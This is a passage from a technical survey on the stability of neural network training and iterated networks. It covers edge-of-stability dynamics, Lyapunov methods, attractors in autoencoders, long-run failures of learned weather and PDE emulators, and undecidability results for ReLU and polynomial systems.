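The function's gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent has an equilibrium or a two-step cycle. For L = ½Sw² and w′ = −w, the function equals (S − 2/η)·w², which changes sign at the edge of stability, S = 2/η. It resembles the function for Hopfield networks with simultaneous updates, which also depends on two consecutive states.

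However, the edge coupling need not fall during training. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derive a continuous model from it, called the rod flow. This model moves the midpoint of w and w′ downhill on A and their separation uphill, so A can rise or fall. The rod flow averages out only the sign flips and still follows the growth and decay of the oscillation. Averaging over the growth and decay as well gives the central flow.

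### Adam and other optimisers

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, combines momentum with a separate scaling for each weight. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The sharpness that matters is then that of the Hessian after the same rescaling. The limit on it is

(2/η)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the momentum setting. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. It is ten times Polyak's 3.8/η because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁ before adding it. As *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out, the ordinary sharpness can keep rising, since training holds only the rescaled one at the limit.

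*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) analyses an additional feedback loop in Adam. An oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises the running average of their squares and shortens the steps until the oscillation shrinks. The smaller gradients then lengthen the steps again. This loop doesn't need the curvature to change, so Adam can stay near the edge of stability even on a quadratic loss, where plain gradient descent either converges or diverges.

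Fong and Yang found that, in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium, the curvature along the direction Adam moved stayed close to the limit. The rescaled sharpness was sometimes far above the limit, because the gradient may have almost no component in the sharpest direction. Consecutive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, as the theory predicts.

Their proofs cover mainly quadratic losses. With momentum, no single norm shrinks at every step even when the curvature stays below the limit, so they use a Lyapunov function that adapts during training. With the curvature scaled so that the limit is 2, this function guarantees contraction up to about 1.991 at Adam's usual settings. At some unusual settings, Adam cycles through four states forever even though the curvature is below 2 at every step. As with the alternating matrices in the linear example, a sequence of individually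 stable maps can be unstable.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared ten optimisers that use different kinds of momentum but not Adam's rescaling. They trained each from the same starting weights at many learning rates, with random batches of 4,096 images. They then multiplied each learning rate by the total weight that the optimiser gives to past gradients. When plotted against this effective rate, the sharpness and loss of all ten nearly coincided until close to the edge of stability, where each optimiser had its own limit.

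At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness fell instead of rising. But every run had 200,000 steps, so the slowest runs had covered very little of the training path and might have sharpened with more steps.

### A learning rule derived from its proof

In adaptive control, engineers choose a Lyapunov function first and derive the learning rule from it. Gilra and Gerstner (2017), in *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning*, do this for a network of spiking neurons that learns to imitate a physical system. A version with one weight shows how the proof works. The real system and the model are

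dx/dt = −x + w*·s

dx̂/dt = −x̂ + w·s + k·e

where s is a known input, w* is the unknown true weight, and e = x − x̂ is the output error, which the model receives as feedback with strength k. Subtracting the equations shows that e changes at the rate −(k + 1)·e − (w − w*)·s. Now add the squared errors of the output and the weight:

V = ½e² + (w − w*)²/(2η)

V changes at the rate

−(k + 1)·e² − (w − w*)·s·e + (w − w*)·(dw/dt)/η

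The middle term could have either sign, and it contains the unknown w*. The learning rule dw/dt = η·e·s makes the last two terms cancel. This leaves dV/dt = −(k + 1)·e², so V never increases and both errors stay bounded.

V also can't drop below zero, so the total of e² over all time is finite. If s is bounded, e can't change arbitrarily fast, so e goes to zero by Barbalat's lemma.

The weight may still be wrong, since V can stay constant at e = 0 with w ≠ w*. If s is always zero, nothing drives learning. If two inputs are equal, the output depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 0 and 3 give zero error, just like the true weights of 1 and 2, until the inputs differ. To prove that the weights converge, we need persistent excitation, meaning inputs that keep varying in enough independent ways.

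The proof also requires that some choice of weights reproduces the system exactly. Otherwise a leftover disturbance d adds e·d to the rate of change of V, and V can then rise whenever |e| is below |d|/(k + 1). Small errors can therefore make the weights drift. Gilra and Gerstner acknowledge this, and their proof for the spiking network assumes that the weights are bounded.

In their simulations, any such drift was too slow to raise the error during training. After 50,000 simulated seconds, a network of 3,000 recurrent neurons reproduced the shape of a nonlinear oscillation without feedback, though sometimes out of phase. Another network learned the overall pattern of the chaotic Lorenz system, but its individual trajectories soon departed from those of the real system.

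### Penalising large updates

Fang, Shahbazi and colleagues (2022), in *Training Dynamics Aware Neural Network Optimization with Stabilization*, turn a Lyapunov condition on training into a regulariser. They write each update as a matrix that acts on the weights with a 1 appended, multiply these matrices to get C, and penalise the operator norm of C when it exceeds 1.

Because of the extra 1, the last column of C consists of c, the sum of the updates so far (discounted if there is weight decay), above a 1. The norm of C is therefore at least √(1 + |c|²), and it can equal 1 only if the updates cancel out. The Lyapunov condition thus rules out learning. Used as a penalty, it pulls the weights towards their starting point. The team recognised that this is restrictive, and in their experiments they reset the starting point at every epoch (each pass through the data).

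They applied the penalty only to the last layer. In a network that counts people in crowds, it reduced the mean error over ten runs from 328 to 265. Gradient clipping, a standard way to limit large updates, reduced it to 301. In an image generator, the penalty made results slightly worse at the default learning rate. At three times that rate, it improved the best score from 9.5 to 8.6 (lower is better), while ordinary training at the default rate reached 8.9. Training at the higher rate later collapsed both with and without the penalty. In ordinary classification, the penalty had no significant effect.

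### Predicting the final loss from Lyapunov exponents

In *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024) computed finite-time Lyapunov exponents for the training of a network with nine weights and biases. They asked whether the exponents could show early in training which runs would end with a very high loss.

They measure success by the probability that a randomly chosen failed run ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results at the earliest and latest of four checkpoints.

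| Predictor | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Best single exponent | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| All nine exponents combined | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| Current loss | 0.960 | 0.989 |

The current loss, which requires no extra computation, predicts failure almost as well as the exponents do. At the earliest checkpoint, it predicts failure better than all nine exponents combined. The team chose the best single exponent after seeing the results, which inflates its apparent performance. They also question whether the small gain from using exponents justifies the extra computation.

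A positive exponent doesn't mean that training fails. With tanh activations, the largest exponent, averaged over training, was positive in 62% of runs, but none ended with a very high loss.

### The Learning Stability Profile

Katende (2025), in *Analytic and Variational Stability in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes one theorem for both layers and training. The Learning Stability Profile records how strongly tiny changes in the input, the initial weights or the updates affect later states. According to the theorem, these sensitivities stay bounded exactly when there is an energy that falls at every undisturbed training step by at least

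γ·(|X|² + |θ|²)

where X is the output of the last layer, θ is the list of weights and γ is a positive constant.

This equivalence fails when the update leaves the weights unchanged. A small change to the initial weights then keeps its size, so the sensitivities are bounded. But the state never changes, so no energy function can decrease. The theorem also equates bounded sensitivities with negative growth exponents, but its proof shows only that they are zero or less, and in this example the exponent for the weights is exactly zero.

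Requiring negative exponents would exclude the example, but the energy condition would still be too strong. Adding up the decreases, as in Korda's proof, shows that the sum of |θ|² over all steps is finite, so the weights must go to zero. Measuring θ from a trained solution instead would require every run to end at that solution, although swapping two hidden units of a network gives different weights with the same loss.

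The theory also makes strong assumptions. It requires bounds on the Jacobians that hold everywhere. For training with random batches, it assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in every direction and so has only one minimum.

Some of the special cases do make testable predictions. For example, training is stable if the step size is below 2μ/(ℓ² + σ²), where μ and ℓ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature and σ describes how the noise grows with distance from the minimum. For a noise-free quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 50, this bound is 0.0008, while the true limit is 0.04, which is 50 times larger. The bound also follows from a standard calculation, without the main theorem.

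For training an ordinary network, the theorem gives no testable number and doesn't predict the edge of stability. Katende presents the exponents as a way to organise design rules, not as precise predictors for particular large models.

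## Why a local guarantee does not settle global behaviour

Katende's theorem needs bounds on the Jacobian at every state. In practice, people usually measure the Jacobian only at the data or near one equilibrium. A network with one state variable and two hidden neurons is enough to show how much this can miss:

f(x) = tanh(4(x − 1)) + tanh(4(x + 1))

This map has five equilibria. Its slope is about 0.01 at 0 and about 0.005 at ±1.9993, so these three are asymptotically stable by the indirect method. The other two lie almost exactly at 1 and −1. The slope there is 4, so they are unstable, and states near them separate quickly.

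| Step | Start at 0.99 | Start at 1.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 1.040 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 1.159 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.439 | 1.561 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 1.978 | 1.96 |

Suppose all the training data lie within 0.5 of the three attractors. The slope at every data point is then below 0.29, so a penalty on slopes above 1 is exactly zero. The slope exceeds 1 only where there are no data, between about 0.67 and 1.33 and between about −1.33 and −0.67.

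A Lyapunov proof is just as limited. V(x) = x² falls at every nonzero state between −1 and 1, which proves that these states converge to zero. No V can prove this for the whole line, because a state that starts at 1.9993 stays there.

The steep stretch between the attractors is unavoidable. A step leaves any two equilibria a and b in place, so the distance between them stays the same. In one dimension, the average slope between them is therefore exactly 1. With more variables, the Jacobian's norm must average at least 1 along the straight line from a to b. If training pushes the norm below 1 near both equilibria and the network keeps them, the norm must exceed 1 somewhere in between.

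### Attractors in trained autoencoders

The two-neuron map reproduces the inputs −2, 0 and 2 with an error of at most 0.0007, so it is a small autoencoder. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found the same behaviour in large autoencoders. They used networks with far more weights than the task needed and trained them until the error was at most 10⁻⁸, which makes every training image an equilibrium for practical purposes. One network had ten layers of 1,024 units and learned 500 small photographs. At all 500, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian was inside the unit circle, so each photograph was an attractor. Another network stored 2,000 handwritten digits as attractors.

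The loss did not reward attraction. If each of the Jacobian's n eigenvalues at an equilibrium were independently as likely to fall inside the unit circle as outside it, the equilibrium would be an attractor with probability only 1/2ⁿ. The team concludes that training itself favours attractors, and proves this for networks trained on a single example.

A single pass through the digit network can return a new digit almost unchanged, but repeated passes turn it into one of the training digits. Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence of where the iteration ends. The photograph network often recovered half-corrupted images, but some corrupted images converged to a different, similar-looking photograph.

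Radhakrishnan and colleagues searched for further attractors in the photograph network by starting from 40,000 test images and 20,000 images of random noise. They found none, though they did find some in other networks. Even a search that finds none could miss attractors with small regions of attraction.

An attractor can also be a cycle. A network trained to map each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* to the next, and the last frame to the first, reproduced the film's frames in order when started from noise. To test a cycle for stability, one multiplies the Jacobians of all its steps and checks whether the eigenvalues of the product are all below 1 in magnitude. For two ten-step sequences of digits, the largest eigenvalue was about 0.0034, or an average factor of 0.57 per step.

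Whether training examples become attractors can depend on the scale of the data. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) analysed extremely wide networks with several training examples and found that the largest eigenvalue dropped below 1 as the norm of the inputs grew.

In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders that compress each image into a short code, and iterated the map from code to code. In a network trained on digits, all codes led to one attractor at first. The number of attractors grew during training and levelled off when the test error did.

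The paper describes most neural maps as contractive. But a contraction has only one equilibrium, so a map with several attractors can contract only locally. One of the paper's theorems assumes that the Jacobian's norm stays below 1 throughout a region containing the data. By the averaging argument above, no convex region with two attractors can meet this assumption.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also acquire attractors that are not in the data. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that they reproduce their training images when the training set is small and generate new images when it is large. At intermediate sizes, they repeatedly generate certain images that are not in the training set, each with its own region of attraction. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports the same transition.

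### Learned simulators in long runs

A learned simulator predicts the next state of a physical system and then takes its own prediction as input. Training usually tests single steps, while a forecast can take thousands. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, split the resulting error in two. Let e(t) be the error after t steps, J the model's Jacobian at the true state, and d(t) the new error that the model makes in one step from the true state. For small errors,

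e(t+1) ≈ J·e(t) + d(t)

Ordinary training reduces d but doesn't control how J carries old errors forward. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) gives this as the reason models with similar one-step accuracy diverge at different rates.

One of Bangera and Gupta's models imitated the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. Its one-step error was 0.4%, but the error exceeded 50% within four steps. Each step would have to multiply earlier errors by about 4.6 to produce that growth. In the real system, small errors grow by only about 1.8% per step on average, so the equation's chaos explains very little of the failure.

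An amplification ratio measures the model's contribution. It is the actual error divided by the error that would result if the same one-step mistakes grew according to the true Jacobian. When the networks were fine-tuned to match the true Jacobian, the error fell by more than 10% in only one of the 34 runs with a ratio of at most 1.25. It fell in all 20 runs with a ratio of at least 4, on average by a factor of 8 for the smaller networks and 55 for the larger ones. The ratio therefore helps to predict whether a Jacobian penalty is worth trying. However, the test systems had only one space dimension, and the method needs a conventional solver whose Jacobian is available.

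Weather models fail in more varied ways. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) ran eight of them for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. The table gives the number of days until each kind of failure appeared in the temperature near the ground. A dash means it did not appear within 730 days.

| Model | Exponential blow-up | Loss of seasons | Too much fine detail |
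|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | – |
| SFNO | – | – | – |
| DLESyM | – | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 126 | – |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

Other variables can fail much earlier. In AIFS, a measure of pressure at mid-altitude blew up after 21 days.

Pangu-Weather's predicted state never grew without bound, but it became constant, with no seasons, probably because the model receives no information about the date. Since weather never settles, a useful model has to keep the state within a realistic range while letting it vary, rather than converge to an equilibrium.

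How far a model can recover also depends on the starting state. When Lehmann and colleagues added noise of one standard deviation to the inputs, Aurora and SFNO removed it and then produced realistic weather. At ten standard deviations, SFNO's noisy run quickly diverged from its clean one, while Aurora's noisy run settled at a constant distance from its clean one. Aurora even produced realistic weather when it started from a picture of a cat. In an earlier test, another model, NeuralGCM, completed stable 40-year runs from only 22 of 37 starting states.

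The one-step error was a poor predictor of how the models behaved over many steps. Removing the skip connections, which carry information past some layers, raised this error by about 5% in SFNO and 11% in a small version of Aurora. But without these connections, SFNO's temperature forecast lost the seasonal cycle after 78 days, and Aurora's after only eight.

### Remedies for long runs

One remedy borrows from implicit numerical methods, which use the next state to calculate the step that leads to it. For dx/dt = −ax with a > 0, the implicit Euler step is

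x(t+1) = x(t) − h·a·x(t+1), so x(t+1) = x(t)/(1 + ha)

The implicit Euler step shrinks the state at any step size, unlike the ordinary Euler step. *Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* (2025) applies this idea to turbulent flow by predicting several future states together and using the later ones to guide the next step. None of the model's runs failed within 20,000 steps, but 7% failed by 200,000. The older methods in the comparison failed from every starting state, usually much earlier.

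*CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) adds a second model that predicts a few physical totals, such as the water in each region, and uses its forecasts to correct the main model. This reduced the error in the ten-year average by 66.6% for one climate model and 46.3% for another.

Corrections can also keep a model stable without retraining. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) describes five runs of the weather model FCN3 with added corrections. All five lasted 50 simulated years without blowing up or visibly drifting.

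*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) argues that learned simulators eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem. That seems too sweeping, since Lehmann and colleagues cite runs of up to 1,000 years with the climate model ACE2. But these runs do not prove that the model will always remain stable. The turbulence model had no failures at 20,000 steps, yet it failed in some longer runs.

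### When a local result is also global

For some systems, stability near the equilibrium guarantees stability everywhere. One way to ensure a single global attractor is to make the map a contraction on the whole space. If we replace each 4 in the two-neuron map with 0.4, its slope is at most 0.8 everywhere, and every state converges to zero. The change also removes the attractors near 2 and −2, so it would be a poor choice for a network meant to store three values.

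Networks of ReLUs without biases offer another case. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, prove that local and global asymptotic stability are equivalent when such ReLUs form a feedback loop with a linear system. Their proof is for continuous time, but the idea is the same in discrete time. For any α > 0,

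ReLU(αx) = α·ReLU(x)

so multiplying a starting state by α multiplies the whole trajectory by α. Suppose every start within a distance δ of zero converges. Any other start can be scaled down until it lies within δ, and the scaled trajectory converges to zero. Scaling it back up gives the original trajectory, which must therefore converge too.

Biases break this symmetry. Consider the closed loop from the section on verifiers, with the controller's gain raised to 2:

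f(x) = 0.5x + 2·(ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6))

Below 0.4, the state halves at every step, so zero is asymptotically stable. But 0.8 is also an equilibrium, since f(0.8) = 0.4 + 2·(0.4 − 0.2) = 0.8. The slope there is 0.5, so 0.8 is a second attractor.

Homogeneous polynomial systems, in which all terms have the same degree D, have a similar symmetry. If Y(t) is a solution, so is λY(λᴰ⁻¹t) for every λ > 0. Local and global asymptotic stability are again equivalent, but this doesn't make either easy to determine.

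### Why no program can decide every case

Iterated networks are hard to analyse because they can carry out any computation. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, construct a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that imitates a simple computer. Its state consists of a line number p and two counters. To lower a counter c by one without going below zero, the network computes ReLU(c − 1). One way to test whether the program has reached line k is to compute

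ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

which is 1 if p = k and 0 at every other whole number. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. With enough instructions, a computer of this kind can run any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it ever reaches the line marked "stop".

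That result is about one starting state. Global stability involves all of them, including fractional values that don't represent any stage of a computation. Blondel and colleagues overcame this difficulty for saturated linear systems, x(t+1) = sat(Dx(t)). The identity from the first section, with which Korda carried their result over to ReLU controllers, was

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

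In the construction, the controller's output is the system's next state. The hidden layer computes ReLU(Dx + 1) and ReLU(Dx − 1), and the output layer subtracts the second from the first and subtracts 1 from the result. With D = 3, for example, the state 0.1 moves to 1.3 − 0 − 1 = 0.3, and the state 0.5 moves to 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, the upper limit. The construction depends on the biases 1 and −1, so this proof doesn't apply to bias-free networks.

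Model predictive control, a common industrial method, has the same limitation. At every step, the controller plans several moves ahead by minimising a cost, carries out the first move and plans again. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* proves its result even for plans of a single step. Take the system x(t+1) = 2Ax(t) + u(t), and let the controller minimise |u|² + |z|², where z is the next state and every entry of z must lie between −1 and 1. Since u = z − 2Ax, the cost is

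|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|²

The best z is therefore sat(Ax), the allowed point closest to Ax, and the closed loop is again a saturated linear system. Another construction in the paper needs only three state variables and six inputs.

### Arnold's question about polynomial systems

*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda's AI-obtained answer to Arnold's question, also starts from a simulated computer. For each input to a fixed program, it constructs a homogeneous polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts on that input. Because the simulated computer may start in a meaningless state, it runs the program for a limited number of steps, then restarts from the correct input with a higher limit, and repeats this until the program halts. If the program halts after T steps, this takes at most about T restarts from any starting state,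 and if it never halts, the restarts never end.

Each restart multiplies the state's distance from zero by some factor greater than one, so the distance stays within a fixed multiple of its initial value only if the program halts. Five variables are enough to make the question undecidable. For homogeneous systems, Korda also shows that the question is decidable with two variables, but it remains open with three or four.

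Shevchenko and colleagues proved the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability. In the proof, they convert any homogeneous system of odd degree into a cubic system with more variables, without changing whether it is stable. For example, a system of degree seven in five variables becomes a cubic system in 35 variables.

Their theorem also implies that local asymptotic stability is undecidable for general polynomial systems of degree three or higher. The indirect method determines local stability when the Jacobian is conclusive, but no algorithm can decide all the remaining cases.

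Checking stability over a given region is also hard. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the region of attraction of a cubic system contains the unit ball, so there is probably no fast method that works for every such system.

A related question is whether trajectories can leave the ball, and a short proof shows that this is NP-hard to decide. Let p be a polynomial whose terms all have degree four, and let the state follow dx/dt = −∇p(x). Then |x|² changes at the rate −2xᵀ∇p(x) = −8p(x). Trajectories therefore stay in the ball exactly when p is never negative, which is NP-hard to check even for polynomials of degree four.

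### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

A search can also fail because it considers the wrong kind of function. The first section gave an example, the globally stable system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* shows why no polynomial works for it, using the exact solution

x(t) = x(0)·e^(−t)·exp(y(0)·(1 − e^(−t))), y(t) = y(0)·e^(−t)

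From (10, 20), the state moves to about (66 million, 2) by time 2.3, and only later converges to zero. A state that starts at (k, 2k) with k > 1 reaches (e^(2(k−1)), 2). A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the first. But a polynomial V that goes to infinity along the line y = 2 grows at least in proportion to x, so its value at the second point grows exponentially with k. Its value at the first point grows only like a power of k, so for large k, V is higher at the second point. The logarithm in V = log(1 + x²) + y² avoids this problem. In the numerical example, this V falls from about 405 to 40.

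*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* gives an example that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even near the equilibrium. In terms of the distance r from zero and the angle θ, the system is

dr/dt = r³·(−1 + 5·cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r²

The state spirals around zero. Its distance r from zero can grow 34-fold during part of each turn, but each complete half-turn multiplies r by e^(−π), or about 0.04. The function V = r²·exp(−5·sin 2θ) offsets the temporary growth, so it always falls, at the rate 2r²V.

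No polynomial of any degree can serve as a Lyapunov function for this stable system, but a ratio of polynomials can. A program that tries polynomials of increasing degree would therefore run forever, while one that also tries ratios would succeed.

### What remains possible for a particular network

Since undecidability concerns whole classes of systems, we may still be able to settle the question for a particular network.

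One way to prove stability is to search for a Lyapunov function V. Korda describes each ReLU, y = ReLU(z), exactly by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The method then searches for a polynomial V that may depend on the values of the hidden neurons as well as the state, which allows a wider range of functions than polynomials in the state alone. It worked on examples with up to 50 state variables and on networks with several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers. If the search fails, a higher degree may still succeed, but no program can calculate in advance, for every stable system, how high a degree is needed.

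A single trajectory that doesn't converge to the equilibrium disproves global stability, and a trajectory that starts at a second equilibrium stays there. A ReLU network divides the state space into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the map has the form x → Mx + c. An equilibrium on a piece must solve (I − M)x = c, so solving this on every piece and keeping the solutions that lie in their own piece finds all the equilibria. For the closed loop with gain 2, they are 0, 0.533 and 0.8.

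Applying the same method to two steps at a time finds all cycles of length two, and longer cycles can be found by taking more steps at a time. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of steps, and since a cycle can have any length, the search may never end. Some trajectories also escape without repeating.

Nishinaka and colleagues have a faster test for their bias-free systems. If their search for a stability proof fails, the solution of a companion problem sometimes reveals a starting state from which the system doesn't converge. In one example with two state variables and five ReLUs, the linear system was stable on its own, but with the ReLUs in the loop, the trajectory from (−0.63, −0.78) moved straight outwards and doubled its distance from zero about every 6.7 time units.

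A guarantee over a bounded region is often enough. A verifier can check a given V there, although this is co-NP-complete in the worst case. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that, for many simple controlled systems, a program can search for a path to a dangerous state and will find one if it exists, but may run forever if it doesn't.

### From the model to the real system

Even a global proof applies only to the map in the proof. If a network has learned that map from data, the real system will differ from it. Let f be the model, f_true the real system and e an upper bound on the distance between f(x) and f_true(x) throughout a region. If V has Lipschitz constant K, then

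V(f_true(x)) ≤ V(f(x)) + K·e

Subtracting V(x) from both sides gives

V(f_true(x)) − V(x) ≤ (V(f(x)) − V(x)) + K·e

So V must fall in the real system wherever it falls by more than Ke in the model. As with the sampling margin, scaling V up doesn't help.

Suppose the model is the two-neuron map and e = 0.01. With V(x) = |x|, K is 1, so V must fall by more than 0.01 in the model. This holds when |x| is between 0.0102 and 0.996, and real states in this range end up within 0.0102 of zero. With V(x) = x², K is 2 on the interval [−1, 1], so V must fall by more than 0.02, which holds only when |x| is between 0.142 and 0.996. The unproved zone around zero is therefore about 14 times as wide with x² as with |x|.

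In general, suppose that each step of the model multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, with κ between 0 and 1. In the real system,

V(f_true(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + K·e

Applying this repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to Ke/κ or arbitrarily close to it. The argument requires the real trajectory to stay in the region where the bounds hold. It will stay there if it starts in a sublevel set V ≤ c inside the region, with c at least Ke/κ, and no real step from that set can leave the region.

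To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, we need an error that vanishes there, so the model and the real system must have exactly the same equilibrium. If the error is at most ε|x| and V falls by at least m|x| in the model, Kε < m is enough to prove convergence.

A contraction also limits how far the model's predictions can drift from the real trajectory. If the model multiplies distances by at most q < 1 and makes an error of at most e in each step, the total error never exceeds e/(1 − q). With e = 0.004 and q = 0.9, it stays below 0.04 however long the forecast is. This bound can't hold for a chaotic system, because an accurate model of one can't be a contraction.

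All these bounds depend on the largest error in the region, while a test set usually measures the average error. A rare large error can send the state to a different attractor. In the two-neuron model, a state of 0.99 moves to 0.96 and then on to zero. If the real system differs by 0.05 in that one step, the state moves to 1.01 instead and ends up near 2, even if the model is exact from then on.
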